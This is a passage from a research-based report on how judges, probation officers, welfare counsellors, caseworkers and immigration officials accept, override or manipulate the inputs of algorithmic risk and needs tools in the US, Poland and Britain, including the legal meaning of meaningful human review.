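Lawyers can openly challenge or defend the score. For *Risk Roulette*, Robson (2024) observed pretrial hearings in New Jersey, interviewed prosecutors and defence lawyers, and analysed data from more than 560 cases. State law requires judges to consider the lawyers' arguments as well as the Public Safety Assessment. Some lawyers disputed the tool's variables, its calculations or its accuracy for a particular defendant. Others accepted the calculation but argued that the court was using the tool improperly.

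The lawyers attacked or relied on the tool depending on which outcome they wanted in each case. The rules that turn scores into recommendations require "No Release" for some crimes, whatever the score. When a defendant charged with one of these crimes had a low score, the defence lawyer could cite the score and the prosecutor could cite the recommendation. Judges' decisions followed predictable patterns when the score and recommendation conflicted, but the patterns were weaker in the rare cases where lawyers did not make these arguments.

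### Which responses are adversarial

Riley classifies officers' interventions by whether rules govern them, whether they leave a record, who can see them and whether they break an explicit rule. This scheme leaves out motive, so distinguishing an adversarial response from ordinary disagreement about a case also requires judging what the officer was trying to do.

| Response | What the record shows | Classification |
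|---|---|---|
| Not reading the score | A match or an override, by coincidence | Ignoring; adversarial only if it is a deliberate refusal to let the tool count |
| Citing the score only when it agrees | A stated reason that may not be the real one | Ordinary discretion, misleadingly explained |
| Formal override for reasons specific to the case | The officer's recommendation and explanation | Ordinary discretion |
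| Formal override of every release recommendation for a type of charge | The same | Adversarial |
| Using a narrative to avoid the 15% limit | The narrative, but no override | Workaround |
| Changing an answer to switch the recommendation | Often only the new recommendation | Workaround; adversarial if the officer does not believe the new answer |
| Corrupting data to make a system useless | False or missing data | Adversarial |
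| Arguing against the tool in court | A public argument | Ordinary discretion |

Formal overrides are the hardest to classify because officers can use the same form to work around the tool or to exercise ordinary discretion. One Virginia officer followed the procedure but had decided in advance to disregard the tool when people were charged with rape, and always recommended against bond for them. An officer who overrides a release recommendation after reading about a credible threat to a witness is exercising ordinary discretion.

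Corrupting data is the clearest adversarial response. Brayne and Christin call it data obfuscation and report it in both the police department and the court. Riley gives the example of police officers who interfered with patrol car antennae so that managers could not hear their conversations.

### Motives

Brayne and Christin attribute resistance to fears that algorithms would devalue professional experience and that managers would use them to monitor staff. Pruss found some evidence of the first fear. One judge told her that voters had elected "a judge, not a robot", and seven of the 15 thought they were better at sentencing than other judges. But most said they complied with the state's sentencing guidelines, which limit their discretion far more than two words on a form do, so protecting their expertise can't be the whole explanation.

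Fear of surveillance explains even less in Pennsylvania, where judges ignored the tool although nobody was using it to monitor them. This does not refute Brayne and Christin, because the police officers they studied were supervised much more closely. People may ignore a tool without any special motive when nobody checks, but they have a reason to corrupt its data when managers use those data against them.

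Doubts about accuracy and fairness were common but often secondary. About half of the judges Pruss interviewed worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity, and some worried about racial bias. They typically raised these concerns only after she asked further questions. A narrow majority of the judges supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process, and many wanted more data than the tool gave them.

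A heavy workload can lead people to avoid risk scores or to rely on them. It gave jail staff a reason to skip interviews, and Pennsylvania probation officers feared a surge in requests for reports. But it led the hurried judge in Esthappan's study to rely on the score.

Pretrial officers also described a fear of blame. The officer who opposed bond in rape cases worried that a released defendant might rape someone else, and preferred to "let the judge override me". Another avoided recommending bond for people accused of child sex offences because of "the optics of the charge", though the officer acknowledged that they often had no criminal record. One agency printed a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect the staff's opinions. These accounts are fairly credible because they do not flatter the people who gave them, but interviewees are less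 likely to volunteer that prejudice or laziness affected a decision.

Some officers were trying to protect defendants from their own behavior. One recommended detention for homeless people who used heroin daily because she feared they would die if released. The tool predicts missed court dates and new arrests, not overdoses, so its scores didn't account for the danger she feared. That doesn't settle whether a court should jail someone for that reason.

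### How common these responses are

Interviews can show that a tactic exists and how it works, but not how often people use it. One officer described testing different answers, but that account is not enough to show whether 2% or 40% of Virginia's officers do the same. Researchers also choose interviewees for variety or reach them through colleagues, so a count such as two judges out of 15 is not a reliable estimate of the share of judges statewide.

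People who agree to be interviewed may differ from those who refuse. Pruss thinks the judges she interviewed knew more about risk assessment than most, and some who declined said it was because they were unfamiliar with the tool. If so, her interviews probably understate how many Pennsylvania judges ignored it. The bias could run the other way for rule-breaking, which people have reason to hide. People can also be wrong about how much they rely on a score, as one Allegheny County screener was.

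A survey covers more people but still relies on self-reports. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations. Many of them could still have disregarded the score, since judges in Dane County usually agreed with recommendations they had not seen.

Courts could measure some of these behaviours directly. Software could keep every version of an assessment, which would show how often an officer revised an answer and whether the recommendation then changed. Esthappan suggests analysing hearing transcripts, which could show whether judges cite scores more often when detaining people than when releasing them.

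### Whether resistance protects defendants

A judge who ignores a recommendation can spare a defendant harm. In some Pennsylvania counties, a presentence report takes 60 days or longer, so following the tool's advice to order one for a low-risk defendant facing a minor sentence could have kept that person in jail longer than the sentence justified. One judge refused to add eight weeks "because some computer program said so". In one of the cities that DeMichele and colleagues visited, the tool recommended against releasing people who repeatedly faced public nuisance charges, because they often missed court. A judge there found this counterproductive and was inclined to override it. Pruss also cites research from Virginia, where strictly following a sentencing tool would have lengthened young people's sentences and judges avoided some of that increase by departing from it.

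But the same research found that Virginia judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Fear of blame also pushes officers towards detention, whatever the defendant's risk. Discretion protects some defendants and harms others, and the interview studies followed too few cases to show which effect is larger.

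A defendant has a better chance of contesting an arbitrary decision when it is made openly. The defence can answer a prosecutor who argues in court that a score is too low, but when an officer decides that odd jobs are not employment, the defence lawyer may see only a recommendation against release. Brayne and Christin warn that predictive tools move discretion into less visible parts of an organisation instead of removing it, and Riley's evidence from Virginia fits this.

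Stricter rules may just move staff discretion to another stage. Kentucky calculates its risk scores in state-run call centres from records, without interviewing defendants, so local officers have little chance to adjust the inputs. But its pretrial officers also write investigative reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use, and Riley notes that they can use these reports to persuade a judge to reject the recommendation.

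## Caseworkers who change the inputs to get a different result

The pretrial officers in Virginia who tried out different answers were preparing a recommendation for a judge, but in many welfare agencies the worker who enters most of the data also makes the decision. If she dislikes a recommendation, she can change what she entered to get a different one, and the agency's records will show that she agreed with the system. Labour offices in Poland used such a system for five years, and staff rarely overrode it, which the government took as a sign that it worked.

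### The Polish questionnaire and the three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, counsellors in Polish labour offices used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) worked out how the program operated from leaked documents and material that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, obtained from the labour ministry through the courts.

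The program scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age, education and time out of work, came from the office's database, and the counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, which counted towards either "distance from the labour market" or "readiness" to work. More points meant worse prospects. The program combined the two totals and suggested a profile, which determined what help the person could get.

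| Profile | Help allowed | Share of unemployed people, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Mainly job placement, with other programmes in justified cases | About 2% |
| II | Job placement and career advice, with the option of training, work experience, a subsidised job or help starting a business | 63–68% |
| III | A few special programmes, which many offices did not run | 29–35% |

People in profile III were neither entitled to most programmes nor required to take part in them. Poland's state audit office concluded that the lack of support helped keep them unemployed.

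The scoring had little scientific basis. Someone who spoke no foreign language got 7 points, while someone who had been out of work for at least two years got 6. The developers had adjusted the points to raise Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers on a scale correlate, rather than to predict who would find a job. The ministry also decided in advance what share of people should fall into each profile, at first 20%, 60% and 20%, and later 15%, 70% and 15%. The developers then set the score boundaries to produce those shares in their data.

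### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

A counsellor could change the suggested profile if she typed a reason into the system. The unemployed person could not appeal. According to ministry figures for the first half-year, counsellors changed 0.58% of the suggested profiles. About half of the counsellors never changed one, and in almost a third of the offices nobody did. Changes seem to have become more common later, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) still put them below 4% in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*.

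*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018), an earlier article based on interviews with counsellors and unemployed people, gives several reasons. Counsellors had very little time to write justifications. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and the average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. The ministry could also see every change, and when a counsellor began to alter a profile, a message reminded her that the system recorded all changes.

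A counsellor can act on any of these reasons without believing that the program was right. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on human oversight has focused on the mental limitations that lead people to over-rely on a system, and has neglected the influence of policy, organisation, professional norms and technology. A counsellor who accepts a profile because she has no time to justify another one may have judged the case well, though in the Polish figures her decision could easily be mistaken for automation bias.

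A 2019 survey confirms that some counsellors accepted profiles they thought were wrong. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues questioned one randomly chosen counsellor in each of 190 offices. Nine percent said they never corrected a profile that seemed wrong, and 24% said they usually did not. Another 9% said they corrected such profiles about half the time, 40% usually, and 18% always.

The ministry nevertheless used the low correction rate as evidence that the tool was valid. It reported that the program assigned people to profiles without mass opposition from staff, and proposed relying on staff intuition to reveal mistakes. Yet it acknowledged in the same series of reports that counsellors avoided making corrections. The ministry later tried to encourage corrections by adding a list of ready-made reasons, which may help explain why corrections became more common.

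### Choosing the answers

Counsellors had more freedom with the answers than with the final profile. The ministry told them to ask questions without showing the possible replies, because it feared that unemployed people would tailor their answers to get more help. The counsellor listened and picked the closest option on her screen. The unemployed person could not see her choice, and some of those Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed had not known that a profiling interview was taking place.

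Often none of the listed answers fitted. One question was about what made it hard for the person to find work, and its list of more than 20 answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor chose "too much competition" for a homeless person whose only problem, in her view, was having no address. If the person was also dirty, she chose "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation". Other counsellors asked further questions until they found a listed reason that applied, such as poor health. Some made sure that the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

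Another question was what people could do to improve their chances of finding work. Many gave conditional answers, saying for example that they would move abroad or commute three hours a day if the pay was good enough. The counsellor had to decide on the spot whether that counted as a yes. Some counsellors also skipped questions when they thought they already knew the answer. For example, they took past refusals of job offers as proof that someone was not motivated.

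In the 2019 survey, 82% of counsellors said they reworded questions in at least half of their interviews, and 61% said they heard an answer that was not on the list in at least half. They were mostly trying to make a poor form usable, and rewording a confusing question is not a workaround. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also found that counsellors sometimes chose inputs to influence the profile, though nobody has measured how often.

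If counsellors corrected at least half of the profiles they thought were wrong, as the survey suggests, and fewer than 4% of all profiles, then they thought at most about 8% were wrong. That is low given how often the form's options failed to fit. Counsellors may have overstated how often they made corrections, or had no clear idea of what the right profile was. They may also have dealt with some disagreements while filling in the form, which the final profile would not show.

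### How one answer can hide a disagreement

Suppose the program suggests profile III for anyone with more than 60 points. Marek, a 54-year-old former warehouse worker, says he would travel two hours to a job if it paid well. Because his answer was conditional, the counsellor leaves the box for long commutes unticked. His total comes to 62, so the program suggests profile III. That would rule out a forklift course, even though the counsellor knows a local firm that wants forklift drivers.

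She could change the profile and type in a reason, but she goes back and ticks the box instead, which lowers the total to 59. The program now suggests profile II and she accepts it. The log shows profile II as both the suggestion and the final decision, with no override.

Ticking the box was a reasonable reading of what Marek said. If he had told her he would never travel that far, the tick would have been false, but the log would have looked the same. Saved versions of the form would show that she went back and changed her answer, but they would not reveal when a counsellor had learned from experience which answers lower the total and ticked the box the first time.

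Suppose this counsellor disagrees with the program in 12 of her next 100 cases. She overrides one suggestion, changes an answer in five cases and lets the other six profiles stand because she is busy. The office will report an override rate of 1%, although she disagreed 12% of the time. The five people whose answers she changed get the help she wanted for them, but she thinks the six whose profiles she let stand get the wrong help.

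### How the Polish system ended

The ministry refused to release the algorithm when Panoptykon asked for it in 2015, and a court ruled against the ministry in April 2016. Poland's human rights ombudsman separately challenged the profiling rules before the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the Tribunal found them unconstitutional because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, specified which personal data the offices could use. The government withdrew profiling in 2019.

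The Tribunal objected on procedural grounds, so its ruling did not establish whether the profiles were accurate or whether counsellors had been able to correct them. Parliament could in principle have put the same list of data into law and left the scoring unchanged.

### Foster-parent payments that depend on a needs score

At a child-welfare agency in the midwestern United States, changing an answer on an assessment could affect both the help a child received and how much money the foster family got. The agency uses the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), a form with 104 items about a child's behaviour, risks and needs. Its designers meant it to help the people around a child share information and plan care. The state later used the scores to recommend mental health services and a level of foster care, and to set the rate it pays foster parents. Caseworkers complete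 the assessment within 30 days of a child's arrival or move, and again every six months, largely from what the foster parents tell them.

Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, observed 55 meetings at the agency and interviewed 20 staff members. Seventeen of the 20 thought of CANS as a tool for setting rates, and one supervisor said that "CANS has become all about the rate." Foster parents are paid more for a child with greater needs, so if they objected to the rate, caseworkers raised the child's scores until the program produced a higher rate. Half of the interviewees said that new caseworkers learned how to do this from colleagues and from experience.

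The payment rule also penalises good care. If foster parents take a child to therapy and the child's behaviour improves, the next assessment will show fewer needs and the payment will fall, while a family that makes no effort may keep the higher rate.

In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) extended the study to two years and 80 meetings and described three reasons caseworkers raised scores. Caseworkers wanted to keep a child in a stable home, since good foster homes were scarce and repeated moves harm children. They also thought the basic rate was too low. Finally, some foster parents pressed them for more money, for example by demanding the $1,500 they had received for a previous child.

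Staff also changed scores for reasons other than money. If CANS recommended a residential centre for a child with severe needs and the centres had no room, staff altered the scores so that they could place the child in a group home or foster home, even one poorly equipped to help. One child became severely ill every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. The assessment covers only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the scores before the illness began.

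These accounts are convincing about the incentive, but they don't show how many scores staff changed or by how much. Only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers, the staff who normally complete the assessments. Most of the others were supervisors or consultants, some of whom described what their colleagues did. However, the agency's data specialists gave the researchers separate examples of cases in which payments kept rising because of inflated scores.

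Caseworkers can also face pressure to lower scores. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study of CANS in which clinical therapists were more likely than caseworkers to record mental health needs. Therapists' employers earn money by treating the needs that therapists find, whereas each recorded need gives a caseworker more appointments to arrange. Therapists are also better trained to recognise these needs, so the difference is not all due to incentives.

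### When staff have a reason to change the inputs

People have little reason to manipulate a score that nobody uses. Bosk and Feely (2020), in *The Goldilocks Problem*, compared child-protection workers in two American states. In one, the risk assessment took precedence over workers' own judgment, while in the other, workers largely left it unused. Formal disagreement could be rare in both states, because workers who must follow the assessment can change an answer to get the result they want, and those who can ignore it have nothing to dispute.

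The second arrangement protects the worker's judgment but doesn't guarantee good data, because people may fill in a form carelessly if they expect nobody to use it. A researcher with both states' records in one database could not tell from the scores alone which ones workers had adjusted and which they had rushed.

The Midwestern agency's managers tried to avoid both problems when they designed their own tool, 7ei, which tracks how children and their carers are coping with trauma. Teams discuss and score seven areas together, and the managers refused to combine the scores into a single index because they believed staff were more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to one number. Staff liked 7ei much better than CANS. But 7ei does not set payments, so its popularity does not show that its design would withstand the pressure that distorted CANS.

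### What later models learn from changed scores

A changed answer stays in the database after the decision. Saxena and Guha report that children at the agency were sent to individual therapy they did not necessarily need, because staff had exaggerated the children's problems to raise a payment. The same records could later mislead the developers of a new model.

Suppose a model is trained to predict which foster placements will break down. Among 100 children with severe needs, 40 placements break down. Caseworkers have also scored 100 children with moderate needs as "severe", and 10 of their placements break down. The database lists all 200 children as having severe needs, with 50 breakdowns, so the model will estimate their risk at 25%. That is too low for the children with severe needs, whose risk is 40%, and too high for those with moderate needs, whose risk is 10%.

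Testing the model on other records from the same agency would not expose the mistake. Caseworkers inflated those scores too, so about 25% of the placements marked "severe" would break down, just as the model predicted. The error would show up only if caseworkers stopped inflating scores or someone assessed the children independently.

Nobody has yet traced this effect from scores known to be inflated to a working model. The closest evidence comes from a different assessment, used in Washington State. More than 30 states have adopted it, and developers have adapted it for newer algorithms. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) compared the scores caseworkers entered with their notes on the same families, using about 2,000 cases. The score indicated no risk in 31.5% of cases where the notes described an unsafe home and 27% of cases where they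 described economic hardship. Conversely, when the notes indicated that a child's ability to protect itself was not a concern, the score showed at least moderate risk in 45% of cases.

These mismatches are not evidence of manipulation, since a caseworker may give a high score for past abuse and then write that the child is safe now because a parent has stepped in. But the mismatches show that a developer who uses only the scores can get a different picture of a family from the one its caseworker described. In the same study, the rating of how well parents cooperated with the agency was the strongest predictor of the overall risk rating, so a model trained on such data may partly learn how families got on with their caseworkers.

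### Correcting the decision and corrupting the record

A programme director at the Midwestern agency defended changing CANS scores. She regarded the assessment as a form of policy, which staff always have to interpret to make it work for people, and said, "I don't think we are gaming the algorithm." Unlike American immigration officials, who changed their tool, the caseworkers controlled only the inputs.

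Her argument is strongest when the form has no accurate answer. A Polish counsellor with a homeless client had to either enter something misleading or leave out the client's main problem. It is also reasonable to resolve an ambiguous answer in a client's favour, as Marek's counsellor did. And since the Polish scoring had never been properly validated, the counsellors were not distorting a reliable measurement.

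The defence is weaker when an accurate answer exists and the worker enters a different one. Raising the scores of the child who fell ill every winter probably led to a better payment decision, because the foster parent would soon have to stop working. But it also put false information about the previous 30 days into the child's file, where a therapist or a later caseworker might assume it was accurate. The agency could have avoided this conflict between a better payment decision and an accurate record by paying a supplement for expected needs, without changing the assessment.

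Workers do not always change inputs to help the client. The Polish counsellors who made sure that homeless people went into profile III shut them out of most programmes. None of these studies followed clients for long enough, or compared enough of them, to show whether changing the inputs left clients better off.

Changing an input can also harm people whom the worker never meets. When the Polish ministry redrew the boundaries between profiles, it used five months of answers that counsellors had entered and aimed for fixed shares. If counsellors had chosen answers that kept some people out of profile III, the ministry would have had to move the boundary and put others in. Changed answers also hid possible errors from the developers, because the rule seemed to be right in those cases. Counsellors who typed in an objection gave the developers a chance to find out that the rule was wrong, and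 the ministry counted these open corrections as one of its reasons to change the boundaries.

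## Immigration enforcement tools in the United States and Britain

The Polish ministry moved the boundaries between profiles partly because of counsellors' objections. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made a similar change to the tool that advises its officers whom to detain, and told staff to expect fewer overrides as a result. In Britain, a Home Office tool recommends action against migrants, and officials have to do more work to reject a recommendation than to accept one.

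### How the American tool reaches a recommendation

ICE piloted its Risk Classification Assessment in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and was using it nationwide by the end of January 2013. The tool recommends whether to detain a person while the government decides whether to deport them. Evans and Koulish published its scoring rules in *Manipulating Risk* (2020), having obtained them through freedom of information requests and a lawsuit.

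An officer first asks about "special vulnerabilities", such as pregnancy, serious illness or sole care of a child. The software then checks whether the law requires detention. It adds up points for danger to the public, mostly from criminal records, and for risk of flight, mostly from an interview. Having a lawyer, a settled address or an American spouse originally lowered the flight score. Each total becomes a low, medium or high rating, and the two ratings together determine the output. At first the software had four possible outputs: release, detention with bond (a sum the person can pay to get out), detention without bond, and "supervisor to determine", which meant the software made no recommendation.

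The officer records whether he agrees with the tool's recommendation and, if not, why. A supervisor then makes the final decision and must type a justification if she overrides the tool. She can look at the facts behind the ratings but doesn't have to. When the output is "supervisor to determine", she can detain or release the person without explaining why, and neither choice counts as an override. Some detained people can ask an immigration judge to review the decision, but many have no lawyer to help them ask, so the first decision often stands.

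### What officers and supervisors rejected

In February 2013, supervisors were overriding 25% of recommendations. Evans and Koulish found two main causes. The most common was expedited removal, a procedure in which officers can order a deportation without a hearing. The tool recommended bond in these cases, and supervisors changed the decision to detention without bond. The second was drunk driving. In about 30% of cases with a drunk-driving charge or conviction, supervisors rejected a recommendation of bond, often because their local office never offered bond to such people.

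*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that ICE officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time and almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that officers may be less willing to depart from detention advice because they answer to supervisors, while judges are independent.

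Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, compared officers' disagreement under two versions of the tool, using ICE's records of 1.4 million assessments.

| Rating for danger to the public | Officers disagreed, version 2.3 (from late 2012) | Officers disagreed, version 6.3 (2015–2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| High | 17.8% | 1.7% |

They interpret the higher rate for low-risk people as a sign of "punitive bias", and the wider gap in the later version as a sign that this bias had grown. The first inference is reasonable, given what Hausman found about the direction of overrides. The second is weaker because the tool had changed. The early version could recommend bond for people rated a high danger, and many supervisors rejected that recommendation. By 2015 the tool recommended detention without bond for all of them, so an officer who favoured detention had no reason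 to disagree. Disagreement in high-risk cases would have fallen sharply even if no officer's views had changed.

Disagreement also rose while the scoring stayed the same. Under version 6.3, the overall rate climbed from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 presidential election approached. A change in the mix of cases explains part of the increase, but Koulish and Calvo estimate that officers also became more punitive.

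### Rewriting the rule to match its users

ICE treated overrides as a sign of a fault in the tool. In January 2014 it changed the scoring and told field offices that the new version would "strengthen alignment" with its priorities and with the decisions staff were already making. It expected supervisors to need to override the tool less often. The table, from the rules Evans and Koulish published, shows what the tool recommended for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain.

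| Danger to the public | Flight risk | 2013 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | No bond |
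| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | No bond |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | No bond |
| High | Medium or high | Bond | No bond | No bond |

In 2014 ICE also lowered the limit for a low danger rating to three points. Suppose police stop a man for driving without a licence, and he has a traffic conviction from two years earlier. Each offence is worth two points, so his total is four. He has a family and a settled address, and his flight risk is low. In 2013 the tool would have rated him a low danger and recommended release. After the change, it would have rated him a medium danger, and the supervisor would have decided whether to release him.

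If supervisors detained 60 of every 100 such men in both years, they would have overridden the tool 60 times in 2013 and never in 2014. Agreement would have risen even though the decisions were the same and the tool was no better at predicting who would flee or commit a crime. ICE's actual override rate fell from nearly 22% in the first year to 7.6% after the 2014 changes, according to a 2015 government review cited in Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*.

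Some of that fall may reflect real corrections. In 2013, ICE changed the tool to recommend detention without bond in expedited removal cases, so supervisors no longer had to make that correction themselves. Supervisors' overrides can also reflect information that only they have and that a developer would want to use. The 2014 changes were not all harsh, since they extended release recommendations to people with a low danger rating and a medium flight risk.

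An agency can learn from overrides only if it checks whether they were right, and ICE seems not to have done so. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the risk factors and received no documents explaining where the factors came from. They found that ICE had based the tougher scores on supervisors' habit of detaining people with criminal records, not on evidence that people with low ratings had gone on to commit crimes. The selective labels problem makes such evidence hard to collect, because when an override leads to detention, no one can observe how the person would have behaved if released. If ICE then adjusts the scores to match the overrides, the next version recommends detention for similar people, and even fewer of them are released to provide that evidence.

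ICE released a smaller share of people after the rules became more lenient. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, calculate that the share of people whose ratings called for release rose from 1.2% to about 17% after January 2014, while the share ICE released fell from 10.4% to 8.0%. Many people whose ratings called for release fell under rules that required detention regardless, so the gap between 17% and 8% isn't a count of overrides.

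The February 2015 version was instead designed to match President Obama's new deportation priorities. Anyone who had entered without permission after 1 January 2014 got 14 points for flight risk. Family and community ties could now take off at most six, leaving eight, and a low rating required one or less. A history of absconding no longer added any points. An administration may decide to concentrate on recent arrivals, but scoring people on their date of entry while ignoring past flight presents that policy as a forecast of who will flee.

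### What happened when ICE removed release

On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE stopped the tool from recommending release for anyone. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, found that New York supervisors had already begun to reject its advice more often. Overrides for people rated a low danger rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, then dropped quickly after the change. Koulish and Evans argue that officers "trained" the algorithm with their dissent. The 2014 memo is good evidence that dissent led to changes in the algorithm at that time. The timing in 2017 is consistent with the same explanation, but the new administration had ordered tougher enforcement early that year, which could have caused both the overrides and the change to the tool.

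Hausman measured the effect of the change by comparing decisions shortly before and after 5 June. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. ICE had removed the tool's release recommendations, most of which officers had been rejecting. It also cut the number of cases that the tool referred to supervisors by two-thirds, so the tool now recommended detention more than nine times out of ten. Officers followed detention recommendations almost as often as before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from the effect of simultaneous changes to the flight scores.

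In 2014 ICE adjusted the tool to match its supervisors' decisions. In 2017 it adjusted the tool again, and this changed their decisions. The override rate would not have indicated a problem after either change.

In a statement reprinted by the ABA Journal, an ICE spokesperson confirmed that the tool could no longer recommend release and added that deportation officers always make the final decision. The spokesperson also said that the tool could still recommend bond, but the rules that Evans and Koulish obtained show that bond recommendations ended in 2015. Bond had also become very rare in practice. From 2017 to mid-2019, the New York office set bond for six of the roughly 7,600 people it detained who were legally eligible for release.

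It is unclear whether ICE still uses the tool in late 2026 or, if it does, whether the tool can recommend release again. Koulish and Evans described it in 2021 as still guiding detention decisions. The most recent study, Hausman's February 2025 article, is about the 2017 change.

### Accepting and rejecting advice at the Home Office

The British tool is Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The campaign group Privacy International spent a year making freedom of information requests before the Home Office released some documents about it. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes how IPIC picks out migrants and recommends them for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. These include detention, removal from the country and denial of services, according to PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms*.

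Outsiders still cannot see all of the rules. The Home Office blacked out parts of the documents. In a separate case, the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection and freedom of information, ruled that the Home Office could withhold details that might undermine immigration controls.

According to training manuals that The Guardian described in November 2024, an official who rejects a recommendation has to write an explanation and tick boxes for the reasons. An official who accepts one doesn't have to explain, but presses a button and confirms that other Home Office records are up to date. Privacy International fears that officials will rubber-stamp recommendations because accepting them is so much easier.

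The Home Office replied that IPIC is a rules-based workflow tool that suggests which case or action a caseworker should consider next. It said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on its individual merits. This describes what officials are supposed to do. Records of how long they spend on each case and how often they reject each kind of recommendation would help show whether they do it. Even a high acceptance rate would not prove that officials accept recommendations without scrutiny, since they, like the judges in Dane County, might often have made the same decision without the tool. The Home Office could find out more by asking officials to decide a random sample of cases before they see what IPIC recommends.

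The extra work of rejecting a recommendation can hurt or help the migrant. It gives a tired official a reason to accept IPIC's recommendation to remove someone, but it also discourages an official who would prefer to act when IPIC recommends no action. The written reasons for rejecting recommendations can help developers correct the rules, but the Home Office does not learn why officials accepted the others, or whether they opened the file.

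The extra work of justifying an override deters staff less when they disagree strongly with the recommendation. ICE supervisors also had to justify overrides but not agreement, and they still rejected about a quarter of recommendations in early 2013. Polish counsellors faced a similar requirement and rarely changed a profile, but they were short of time and closely watched, while the ICE supervisors had firm local policies to defend.

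### What "meaningful human involvement" means in British law

Data protection law treats a decision differently if nobody was really involved in making it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rules, which are now Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law. Article 22A says that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It covers decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, as detention and removal plainly do. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of personal characteristics. A system of fixed rules can also profile people, so IPIC may do so even if it is "rules-based".

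Under Article 22C, an organisation that makes a significant decision solely by automated means must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties do not apply if an official was meaningfully involved, so the Home Office has a strong incentive to show that its caseworkers' reviews are meaningful.

The Act does not define meaningful involvement, though Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about it. European regulators' 2018 guidelines, written for the earlier law, said that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. By that standard, an official who reads each file before accepting the recommendation is meaningfully involved, even if she accepts nearly all of them, but an official who accepts 60 recommendations in half an hour without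 opening a file is not.

The ICO's detailed guidance for organisations, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, uses the same definition as Article 22A. The law firm Wiggin's summary, *Automated decision making*, covers the ICO's 2026 consultation draft and reports that the ICO wants to give "decision" a broad meaning. This could matter for IPIC, because the Home Office says the tool only suggests what to look at next. If choosing whose case comes up for removal is itself a significant decision, a careful review at the end may not be enough.

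Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The old Article 22 generally prohibited solely automated decisions of this kind, with narrow exceptions, while the new articles generally permit them with safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health and ethnicity, both of which The Guardian listed among IPIC's inputs.

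Privacy International complained to the ICO in August 2025, before the change. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* says that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review, from IPIC and from a second tool used in reviews of electronic monitoring. If officials were found to have rubber-stamped the advice in decisions made before February 2026, the Home Office could have broken a prohibition. For later decisions, it might only have owed people the Article 22C safeguards.

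### The older duty to inquire

An official who signs off a recommendation must also ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in the Tameside case of 1976 that decision-makers have this duty. It applies whether or not data protection law treats the decision as automated.

Suppose IPIC recommends removing a woman whose last application failed. Her file contains a new letter from a hospital, which the tool does not use. An official who reads the letter and still decides on removal may have met the duty, even if another official would have decided differently. An official who presses "accept" without opening the file has a much weaker defence, because the recommendation did not take the letter into account. He did not have to give reasons for accepting, so he may also have no record showing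 that he considered the letter.

The duty is not demanding. Officials can rely on colleagues' summaries, and courts usually let them decide how much to investigate unless the choice was unreasonable. The woman would also have to bring a legal challenge, which is difficult if she doesn't know that a tool recommended her removal. Article 22C would require the Home Office to tell her about a solely automated decision, but not about one in which an official was meaningfully involved.

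## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

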